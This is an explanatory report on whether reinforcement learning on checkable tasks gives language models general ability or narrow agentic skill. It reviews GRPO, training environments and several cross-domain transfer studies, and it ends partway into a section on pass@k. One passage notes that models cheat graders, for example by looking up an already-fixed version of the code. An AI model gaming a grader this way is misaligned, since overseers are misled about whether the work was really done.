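# Does post-training on verifiable tasks produce general intelligence or specialised agentic competence?

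## Training on checkable tasks, and what general ability would mean

Developers build a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, and it turns the text predictor into a system that answers questions, writes software and operates other programs. Since late 2024, a growing part of post-training has been practice on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, code that must pass tests, and simulated office jobs with a correct end state. Models trained this way have become much better at mathematics and programming. People disagree about whether they have also become more capable in general, or mainly better at the kinds of task they practised. The answer affects how much the method can improve models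 at work that no program can check.

### From predicting text to practising tasks

Models still see most of their training data during pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes pretraining on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. Post-training then begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example solutions. Next come reinforcement learning and then distillation, in which the model learns to match the predictions of teacher models. Reinforcement learning has become a substantial part of training. For an earlier model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a reinforcement learning budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

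SFT requires somebody to supply the solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and needs only a score for each. For some years that score came from a second model, the reward model, which was trained to imitate people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented post-training recipe, replaced the reward model with a short program that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward only if it is right. *Tulu 3* called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The run used only about 30,000 prompts, covering school and competition mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as a precursor of today's reasoning models.

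*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) took the idea further. DeepSeek skipped SFT and trained a pretrained model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic problems. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had given it examples of how to do so. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single answer and stayed weak at writing and open-domain questions, so DeepSeek added further stages, with other kinds of data, to make a usable product. These results can support either answer to this report's question.

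### One update, step by step

A widely used algorithm for this training is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training.)

A model might be given a mathematics problem whose answer is 42. It picks its tokens with some randomness, so it can produce eight different attempts. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with 42. Two match and receive a reward of 1, and the other six receive 0.

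Those raw rewards are not yet very informative, since a success on a question the model nearly always gets right should count for less than a success on a hard one. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), handles this by training a second network, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and uses the group's own average. The "advantage" of attempt *i*, meaning how much better it did than its siblings, is

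$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

Here the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight values sum to zero before rounding. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the two successful attempts more probable and the tokens in the six failures less probable.

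Two brakes keep the adjustment small. For every token the algorithm computes a ratio $\rho$, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. What it maximises is

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

averaged over tokens and attempts. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a token in a successful attempt earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. The other brake is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have drifted from those of a reference copy.

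In GRPO the model learns from its own attempts, good and bad, whereas in SFT it learns from text that somebody else wrote. Every token in that text counts equally, and nothing pushes the model away from a bad answer.

The program marks only the final answer, so every token in a successful attempt receives the same +1.73, whether it belongs to a careful check, a half-remembered theorem or a lucky guess. Over thousands of questions, whatever appears more often in successes than in failures becomes more likely. That could be a habit that helps with almost any task or a trick that works only on competition problems. The formula does not distinguish between the two, so answering the title question requires experiments.

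The formula limits which tasks are useful. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that supply them. They heard that buyers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Developers also vary the formula. *DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, which would turn the advantages in the example into +0.75 and −0.25. Training also repeats the step many times. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps, or roughly 5.3 million attempts.

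### The same loop in a simulated workplace

Unlike a mathematics problem, which needs one long answer, an agentic task takes many steps, with the world responding in between. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as an instruction followed by alternating actions and observations, then a single reward between 0 and 1 that covers every click and command in the run. The rest of the loop is as before. In the paper's experiments, the model runs through each task eight times, and GRPO compares the eight runs.

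Such a task takes place in an environment, which consists of the actions the model can take and whatever determines their effects. The task adds an instruction and a grader. In one example from Barber and Denain, the model must fix a bug in a code repository with a failing test suite, and the grader reruns the tests. In another, the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for given dates on a clone of Airbnb. In a third, it builds a pivot table in a clone of Excel, and the grader compares the table with a reference solution. Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000 each, and a good part of that money is spent on stopping models from cheating the grader, for instance by looking up a later version of the code in which the bug was already fixed.

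Models can now build some of the environments themselves. DeepSeek's synthesised tasks, which the company describes as hard to solve but easy to verify, include planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no city, hotel, attraction or restaurant repeated, and a second-day budget that depends on the price of the hotel. Finding an itinerary requires searching a large number of combinations, but a short Python function can check the result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 4,417 general tasks of this kind, in 1,827 environments, alongside 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 coding tasks and 5,908 tasks that require running code to solve a problem. The "general" tasks were therefore about one in twenty of the total.

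Nine months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* described running millions of simulated machines at once. It used no new algorithm and credited essentially all of the post-training gains to the scale, diversity and verifiability of the tasks and environments. This is useful evidence about where progress comes from, but weaker evidence about transfer, because the report's training curves track coding-agent benchmarks and coding was a large part of the model's post-training.

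### Two possible worlds, and one in between

Transfer is a change in performance on kinds of tasks that the training did not include. If training on checkable tasks produces general intelligence, transfer should be large and extend to tasks that look nothing like those in training. If it produces specialised agentic competence, the gains should be limited to the trained tasks and similar ones, and a model will seem general only because its developer trained it on so many kinds of tasks.

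In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it gets better results everywhere. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each need their own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. AI has resembled each world at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models had only learned to predict web text, yet they beat specialised systems on a range of language tasks.

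Benchmark scores look much the same whether or not models have a general ability. Models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, which is the statistical finding Burnham starts from. This would happen if one ability drove all the scores, or if well-funded companies worked on everything at once. Progress could continue in the second, contingent case too, but Burnham argues that every percentage point would have to be paid for, and that improvement would last only as long as the money and the training data did.

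In a deep world, a model trained only on code repositories should also get better at spreadsheets, legal questions and unfamiliar puzzles, whereas in a contingent world it would get better only at code.

A third possibility is that repository work might teach habits, such as rereading the instructions, testing before submitting, noticing and undoing mistakes, and keeping going for hundreds of steps. Those habits would help with the spreadsheet job and with most jobs that offer tools and feedback. They would not teach the model contract law, or which of two sound arguments a judge is likely to accept. The model would improve across a broad range of agentic benchmarks but barely improve on questions where the difficulty lies in the subject itself. These habits would be easy to mistake for general ability if we looked only at the agentic scores, or for specialised competence if we looked only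 at the legal questions, so a fair test needs unfamiliar tasks of both kinds.

### The laboratories' bet

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the AI labs are betting on training with millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of diverse environments. They expect this to produce general problem-solving skill, including the ability to keep making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. At that point, he says, they would more or less have built artificial general intelligence. Patel doubts that this training will carry over to fields that nobody can simulate, but he calls the matter an open empirical question.

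This is an outsider's summary, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said something similar himself in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel had asked why anyone would build environments to teach a model Slack or Excel if the model could soon learn such things on the job. Amodei answered that the aim is not to cover each skill, and he drew an analogy with pretraining. He said that GPT-1, which was trained on a narrow body of literary text, did not generalise well, and that generalisation began to appear with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad scrape of the web. Given a list of house sizes and prices, a model would continue the pattern, doing a rough linear regression it had not been taught. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as it moves from competition mathematics to code and then to many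 other tasks.

Amodei was slightly unsure about tasks that are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, but said that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He gave no figures to support this, and his company has a large financial stake in the claim. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

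Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made an earlier version of the bet in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. Their interest was still more direct, since they wrote for Mechanize, a firm that builds training environments. They conceded that reinforcement learning on narrow tasks generalises poorly and breaks down outside the contexts seen in training, and proposed training on a wider range of tasks. They estimated that DeepSeek-R1's training problems amounted to about six years of human work, and that a run as costly as frontier pretraining would need something like 10,000 years. But they doubted that their preferred kind of practice, rebuilding existing software from a specification, would make a model competent at high-level management. Their view is fairly close to the in-between possibility.

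People who expect training on checkable tasks to produce general ability already expect weak transfer from a single environment, so an experiment that finds it does not refute them. They predict that transfer grows with the variety of environments. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this variety from the number of tasks: adding tasks broadens what an agent learns to solve, while adding environments broadens where it learns to operate. It adds a third quantity, the variety of harnesses, meaning the software through which the model receives information and issues its actions. A million more bug fixes in the same kind of repository would increase only the number of tasks.

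### Why fresh tasks from the same environment settle little

Machine learning researchers usually set aside part of the data, train a model on the rest, and test it on the part they set aside. This detects memorisation, because a model that has only stored the answers to its practice problems will fail on new ones.

Testing a model on new tasks in its training environment does not show whether it has gained general ability, because a model with only local skill would also pass. New shopping tasks on the same simulated website, for example, have the same buttons, page layout and grader as the practice tasks. Xi and colleagues therefore call a test held-in if it uses the training environment, even with new tasks, and held-out if it uses a different environment. They observe that most published evaluations of such agents are held-in. R1-Zero's large gain on AIME is also a held-in result, since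 the model had trained on mathematics.

*Tulu 3* shows how much the choice of test matters. After RLVR, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose separate training questions it had practised on. It also rose from 81.1% to 82.4% on instruction following, which it had practised too. But it slipped from 68.7% to 68.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and its average over six safety tests fell from 87.2% to 85.5%. The average across all the tests rose from 64.4 to 64.8. These are small changes from a small run, so they are weak evidence, but the GSM8K result alone would overstate the overall improvement.

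Tasks described as held-out can still resemble the training tasks. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning on questions related to two English-language mathematics benchmarks improved the model on every benchmark tested. It classes all the other benchmarks as out-of-domain, but they were still mathematics, some of it in Chinese, so this is real transfer, but between fairly similar tasks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, makes the bolder claim that more reinforcement learning on agentic tasks also improves performance on other types of task. However, the training environments already included debugging, terminal work, web development and general tool use, so some of those other types may not have been very different from the training tasks.

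The difficulty is worse with the leading commercial models because their developers do not publish what went into training. Burnham would like to see an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual, to find out whether scores on it rise along with scores on other benchmarks. He admits that outsiders cannot tell what is unusual for a model when they do not know what it was trained on.

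## Training on one subject and testing on others

A direct test of transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Two groups did this in 2025, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other, although their measurements differ less. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, concluded that reinforcement learning mostly improves a model on subjects close to those it practised. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, concluded that a model generalises well after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

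### Eighteen models and their starting points

Hu and colleagues first surveyed models that others had trained. They collected 466 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and narrowed them to 31 that had definitely gone through reinforcement learning. They kept the 12 whose developers had disclosed the training data and had started from a model that could already follow instructions. They then added one more coding model, followed by any larger versions of the models they had, for a total of 18. These range from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

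The study compared each model with its own base model on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five in subjects that depend on knowledge, including medicine, law and finance. The score was pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and benchmarks with more problems counted for more in the averages. Average pass@1 rose by 2.87 percentage points on the subjects a model was post-trained on and fell by 3.19 points on the others.

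Individual models varied widely around those averages. Eight of the 18 models got worse even at the subjects they had practised. Outside those subjects, three models lost more than 23 points each, which is enough to account for the whole average decline. The median change was −2.5.

One of those three, a coding model called Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B, gained 30.12 points in programming and lost 23.31 elsewhere. Nearly all of the loss came from LegalBench, a very large set of legal questions, where its score fell from 61.7% to 17.5%. Its score rose from 11.4% to 80.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 22.8% to 76.1% on TabFact, where the task is to judge whether a table supports a statement. If all nine benchmarks outside programming counted equally, the model would have gained about 14 points on them.

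The 30-point gain is doubtful too. The base model scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of easy programming problems, probably because it did not present its code in a form the grader could read. The 14-billion-parameter version of the same model gained about 25 points in programming and 24 outside it, so these models are poor evidence for either side.

Hu and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they grouped the results by subject. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, and lost 0.27 on the knowledge benchmarks. They also report large average gains in mathematics and programming for models trained on knowledge-heavy subjects, but the two finance models in the survey got worse at both, so those gains must come from other models in the group.

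### One small model, three subjects

The 18 models differ in data, algorithm and other respects, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They then trained three copies with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from a single area: mathematics, programming, or knowledge questions with short checkable answers. The table gives the change in percentage points on seven of the benchmarks.

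| Practised on | GSM8K (maths) | AIME 2024 (maths) | MBPP (code) | BigCodeBench (code) | MedQA (medicine) | LegalBench (law) | FinBench (finance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +4.2 | +4.0 | +4.0 | −0.3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | −7.3 |
| Programming | −4.7 | +1.7 | +6.6 | +14.1 | −3.9 | +0.5 | −4.8 |
| Knowledge | +1.0 | +4.4 | +1.9 | −1.2 | −4.0 | −0.2 | −10.6 |

Training on mathematics improved results on most of the programming tests. Training on programming did not clearly improve mathematics, so the mutual benefit that Hu and colleagues describe comes from their survey, not this experiment. Training on knowledge questions helped a little with mathematics and had no clear effect on programming. None of the three copies improved significantly on the subjects it was not trained on, taken together.

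The copy trained on knowledge questions also got worse at the knowledge benchmarks, even though its reward on the training questions rose by 71%. Those questions came from many school and university subjects, whereas the benchmarks cover medicine, law, finance and a few other areas. Tasks grouped under one label can have little in common, and in this case even the benchmarks in the "trained domain" differed in part from what the copy had trained on.

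Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of reasoning each subject needs. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 benchmark tasks, used GPT-4o to label each step of its reasoning (such as planning, calculating or checking), and measured how much the mix of steps differed between subjects. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge. This fits the idea that similar subjects help each other. But the measure gives the same value in both directions, so it cannot explain why mathematics helped programming more than programming helped mathematics.

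Longer training on mathematics widened the gap. After 100 steps the model had gained 1.74 points in mathematics and lost 0.31 elsewhere, and after 1,200 steps it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47. Changing the starting model had a larger effect. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 elsewhere. The two runs therefore differ on whether practice in one subject helps with others, although Hu and colleagues treat them as the same result because the gap between the two numbers is again about five points. The Llama model's score on MedQA rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. It can hardly have learned that much medicine from mathematics problems, so much of the improvement probably comes from how it gives its answers.

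### Learning mathematics by practice and by imitation

Huan and colleagues tested whether the way a model learns mathematics affects its other abilities. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had only gone through pretraining, and trained two copies on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and the other with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions written by a larger model, after discarding the wrong ones.

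| Benchmark | What it tests | Base | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics tests | average | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA | healthcare exams | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA | questions about a passage | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
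| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval | following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval | spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

The two copies became almost equally good at mathematics. The reinforcement learning copy also improved on all eight other tests, while the SFT copy got worse on six of them. Researchers call this kind of loss, where training on something new damages abilities the model already had, catastrophic forgetting.

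In one example from the paper, the researchers asked the models for a resignation email to a boss, with a title in double angle brackets, and told them to repeat the request before answering. The reinforcement learning model repeated the request and wrote the email. The SFT model reasoned about the instructions as if they were a mathematics problem and went round in circles for more than 3,000 tokens. It had picked up the style of its training examples and used it on a task it did not suit.

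To put transfer into a single number, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each benchmark *b* in a group *g*, they divide the change in score by the base model's score, and then average over the group:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g}\frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

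An index of 100 means that scores on a group of tests improved as much, in relative terms, as scores on mathematics did, and a negative index means that they got worse. Reinforcement learning had an index of +79.6 and SFT +68.6 on the four "other reasoning" tests (science, programming, planning and healthcare). On the four "non-reasoning" tests at the bottom of the table, reinforcement learning had an index of +29.3 and SFT −41.2.

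The index is very sensitive to low starting scores. The base model scored only 10.7% on ACPBench, so its relative gain there is over 500%, which dominates the index for other reasoning. The questions are multiple choice, so a score that low suggests the base model often failed to give a usable answer. Without ACPBench, the index for other reasoning drops to about +15 for reinforcement learning and about zero for SFT. Without CoQA, the +29.3 for non-reasoning tasks drops to about +5. A second SFT copy, trained on shorter solutions, scored +741.5 on other reasoning mainly because it had barely improved at mathematics, which made the index's denominator tiny. The raw scores support a more modest claim than the index does, which is that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped substantially with science and programming, helped a little with most other tasks, and did no visible damage.

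Some of those gains are small compared with what direct training can achieve. Training on mathematics raised the IFEval score from 69.2% to 70.0%. After Alibaba's own post-training, which covered far more than mathematics, the same base model scored 90.5% without extended reasoning.

Huan and colleagues also surveyed more than 20 open models. All nine of the SFT models for which they list an index got worse on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six reinforcement learning models improved. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of the SFT models started from instruction-tuned models and the reinforcement learning models from pretrained ones. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scores 64.6% on HaluEval and the pretrained version 17.2%, so the instruction-tuned version's score can fall much further. The one reinforcement learning model that got worse, DAPO-Qwen-32B, started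 from a base model that already did well on these tasks, and its IFEval score fell from 83.8% to 59.8% after training.

### Why practice does less damage

The difference between the methods is much harder to dismiss in the controlled experiment, where both copies had the same starting point. It probably arises because the methods train on text from different sources. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so it only shifts probability between things the model was already fairly likely to write. SFT on another model's answers also teaches that model's phrasing, which has nothing to do with whether the answers are right.

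Huan and colleagues measured how far each copy had moved from the base model. On instruction-following prompts, the KL divergence from the base was 0.019 for the reinforcement learning copy and 0.283 for the SFT copy trained on short solutions. On a simple algebra puzzle, 15 tokens in the reinforcement learning model's answer ranked differently than they did in the base model, compared with 390 in the SFT model's much longer answer. The reinforcement learning run had no KL penalty, so its objective did not explicitly penalise moving away from the base. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 50 times higher in the SFT run, which may have caused part of the drift.

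The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* presented at the 2026 ICML conference adds more experiments. It identifies "on-policy" training, in which a model learns from text it wrote itself, as the main cause of transfer, whether the training uses reinforcement learning or supervised learning. If that is right, the checkable reward explains less of the transfer, and a developer could get much of the same benefit from another method that trains the model on its own output.

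### Six subjects, three thousand problems each

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested more combinations in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They assembled GURU, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six areas. To test transfer, they trained a separate copy of the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B for each area, using 3,000 problems from that area. The table gives gains over the base model in percentage points. "Simulation" means predicting a piece of code's output, or the input that produced a given output, without running the code.

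| Practised on | Maths | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 |
| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 |

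Training on almost any subject improved mathematics. Science questions raised the mathematics score by 16.5 points, nearly as much as mathematics problems did. On Zebra puzzles, which test logic by having the solver work out from clues who lives in which house, the base model scored 4.1%. Training on logic raised that score to 42.2%, but training on any one of the other five subjects left it between 4.1% and 4.7%.

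Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. In their account, the base model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost any subject could bring out that knowledge, but it contained far fewer logic grids, so the model had to learn that skill directly. The researchers could not inspect the data, but their hypothesis fits the results well, and the 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

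The grid contains no losses, perhaps partly because of how the researchers chose which results to report. They tested each run on all 13 tasks every ten steps and kept the version with the best overall average, which favours versions that had not yet got worse at any task. Each task had at most 200 questions, so the 1.5-point gain in simulation from training on mathematics amounts to about three questions.

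A further experiment suggests that the difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. A model trained on harder mathematics problems scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for a model trained on an unfiltered mix. On HumanEval, a set of easy programming problems, the model trained on harder problems scored 73.1% and the other scored 82.3%. The base model had scored 72.6%, so training on the harder problems produced almost no improvement on HumanEval.

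### A training update smaller than a kilobyte

A year after *Breaking Barriers*, Zhu and Kang returned to the subject with Alur in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). They wanted to guarantee a minimum accuracy on problems that a model has not seen. Such guarantees are stronger when everything that training changed can be described briefly. They therefore trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, distilled the result into a second copy in which only 3,984 numbers could change, and rounded each number to one of five values. The update takes less than 8,000 bits, or about one kilobyte.

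They did this separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and SQL (the language for querying databases), and then tested each specialist on the other three subjects. For these tests the guaranteed minimum is the measured accuracy minus an allowance for luck:

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here *m* is the number of problems, *n* is the number of answers to each, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 4,096 problems, 64 answers to each and a δ of 5%, the allowance is about 2.4 percentage points.

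In nine of the 12 pairs, even the guaranteed minimum was higher than the base model's accuracy. Training on mathematics helped most. It improved results in all three other subjects, and the guaranteed minimum on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. Mathematics was also the hardest subject to improve by training on another. The worst result came from training on SQL and testing on mathematics, where the guaranteed minimum was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy. With the allowance added back, the drop in measured accuracy was closer to 1.6 points.

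The general-knowledge test includes questions from MedQA and LegalBench, so the 25.9-point gain is the kind of transfer that Hu and colleagues had failed to find. A one-kilobyte update cannot hold much medical or legal knowledge, so it must mostly have changed how the model uses what it already knew or how it presents its answers. Presentation may matter a good deal, because the knowledge grader accepts only answers in a mathematical "box", a format the mathematics specialist had practised.

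### Why the results differ

Differences between the starting models probably explain more than anything else. Hu and colleagues started with a model that already scored 84.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, because it had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The models used by Huan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues started at 60.4% and 57.0%. A model fresh from pretraining often rambles or puts its answer in the wrong place. Training on any checkable task corrects these faults, which raises scores on every test with a strict grader. To get past this early phase, Cheng and colleagues trained each model until its scores levelled off. That makes the comparison between subjects fairer, but the gains over the base model still include whatever came from correcting these faults.

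The choice of tests matters too. Huan and colleagues did not test law or finance, where Hu and colleagues saw some of the clearest failures, and Hu and colleagues did not test planning or reading comprehension. Where the tests overlap, the results are fairly similar. After training on mathematics, LiveCodeBench scores rose by 2.8 points in one study and 10.9 in the other. Scores on medical questions fell by 2.8 points on MedQA and rose by 2.6 on HeadQA. Both sets of results suggest that training on mathematics helps with programming and does little for medicine. These experiments provide little evidence about agents that move between environments, or about writing and conversation, where *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that transfer is asymmetric.

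The two papers also make different comparisons. Hu and colleagues compare gains inside and outside the practised subject, so a model that improves at everything can still fail their test if it improves less outside that subject. Huan and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with SFT, which harmed performance on other subjects so much that a method with no effect on them would have looked good by comparison.

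There is only weak evidence that model size explains the different results, although the first experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the second used one with 14 billion. Zhu and colleagues found broad gains at 4 billion, and the patterns in the GURU experiment were similar at 7 and 32 billion. No experiment here compared two models that differed only in size, where one transferred its gains to other subjects and the other did not.

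### From small models to frontier ones

Researchers outside the leading companies can run experiments on small models that they cannot run on those companies' systems. They can choose the starting point, train on a single subject and know what was in the data. These experiments show that training on one subject can improve performance on some others, that this transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other, and that training by imitation can damage abilities that training by practice leaves intact. Results on the Zebra puzzles also show that a model can improve greatly at mathematics, programming and science without getting any better at a kind of reasoning it has rarely encountered.

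These effects could be larger or smaller in a frontier model. The runs used between 3,000 and 47,000 problems from one subject, usually for a few hundred steps, and each problem called for a single answer. Frontier developers train on many subjects at once, with tools, for far longer. Their models know more from pretraining, so practice might bring out more. But they also answer questions properly before this training begins, so they would gain less from learning to present an answer. The experiments don't show which of these two differences matters more.

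The developers are betting on varied training, but the small experiments provide only limited evidence on whether it works. Hu and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of all three subjects, and it gained 1.91 points in programming but lost 3.62 in mathematics and 2.17 on knowledge. In the GURU grid, however, training on a mixture of all six subjects worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone. This is useful for building a broad model, but it doesn't show transfer, because the mixture included every subject tested.

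Cheng and colleagues then trained models on the full collection and included two tests from outside the six subjects in the evaluation, IFEval and LiveBench (a regularly updated mixture of tasks). At 7 billion parameters, the GURU model scored lower on both than a model trained mainly on science and mathematics. At 32 billion, the GURU model tied with the best rival model on IFEval and led by 5.5 points on LiveBench, though LiveBench includes mathematics and programming.

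## What reinforcement learning adds to the base model

Several of those experiments suggested that practice on one subject had brought out knowledge the model already had. This raises the more basic question of whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, any general ability the model has must come from pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) only improves reliability. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. Researchers have since disagreed, partly about what scoring models over many attempts measures.

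### Many attempts at the same problem

The measure they used, pass@k, extends pass@1 to the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on every attempt, then all *k* attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Since *p* is unknown, researchers run *n* attempts and count the successes, *c*. Substituting *c/n* for *p* gives results that are too low on average when *k* is above 1, because the function $(1-p)^k$ is convex and so overestimates and underestimates of *p* do not cancel out.

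Yue and colleagues use a better estimator from earlier work on code generation. Imagine drawing *k* of the *n* attempts at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible draws, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. The estimate is the share of draws with at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Each draw is a set of *k* independent attempts, so it contains only failures with probability $(1-p)^k$. The share of all-failure draws therefore averages exactly $(1-p)^k$, and the estimate is right on average too. In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight attempts succeeded. If *k* is 4, 15 of the 70 possible draws contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Substituting *c/n* for *p* would have given 68%.

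Which of two models scores higher can depend on *k*, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model would be expected to solve more problems when *k* is 1, but the base model would be expected to solve more when *k* is 100.

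| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

With 18 or more attempts at each problem, the base model solves more problems than the trained model. The trained model is still the better choice for someone who wants one answer, because it is more than ten times as likely to give a right one. But after training, it can no longer solve two in every five problems.

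However, a model can score lower at *k* = 64 without having lost an ability. If the trained model still had a 0.5% chance per attempt of solving each remaining problem, its pass@64 would be 71%, far below the base model's. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, it would solve nearly all of them.

### What Yue and colleagues found

Yue and colleagues tested models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its reinforcement-learning-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem (*k* = 128).

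They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. They used GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested the model on 821 others. The figures are percentages.

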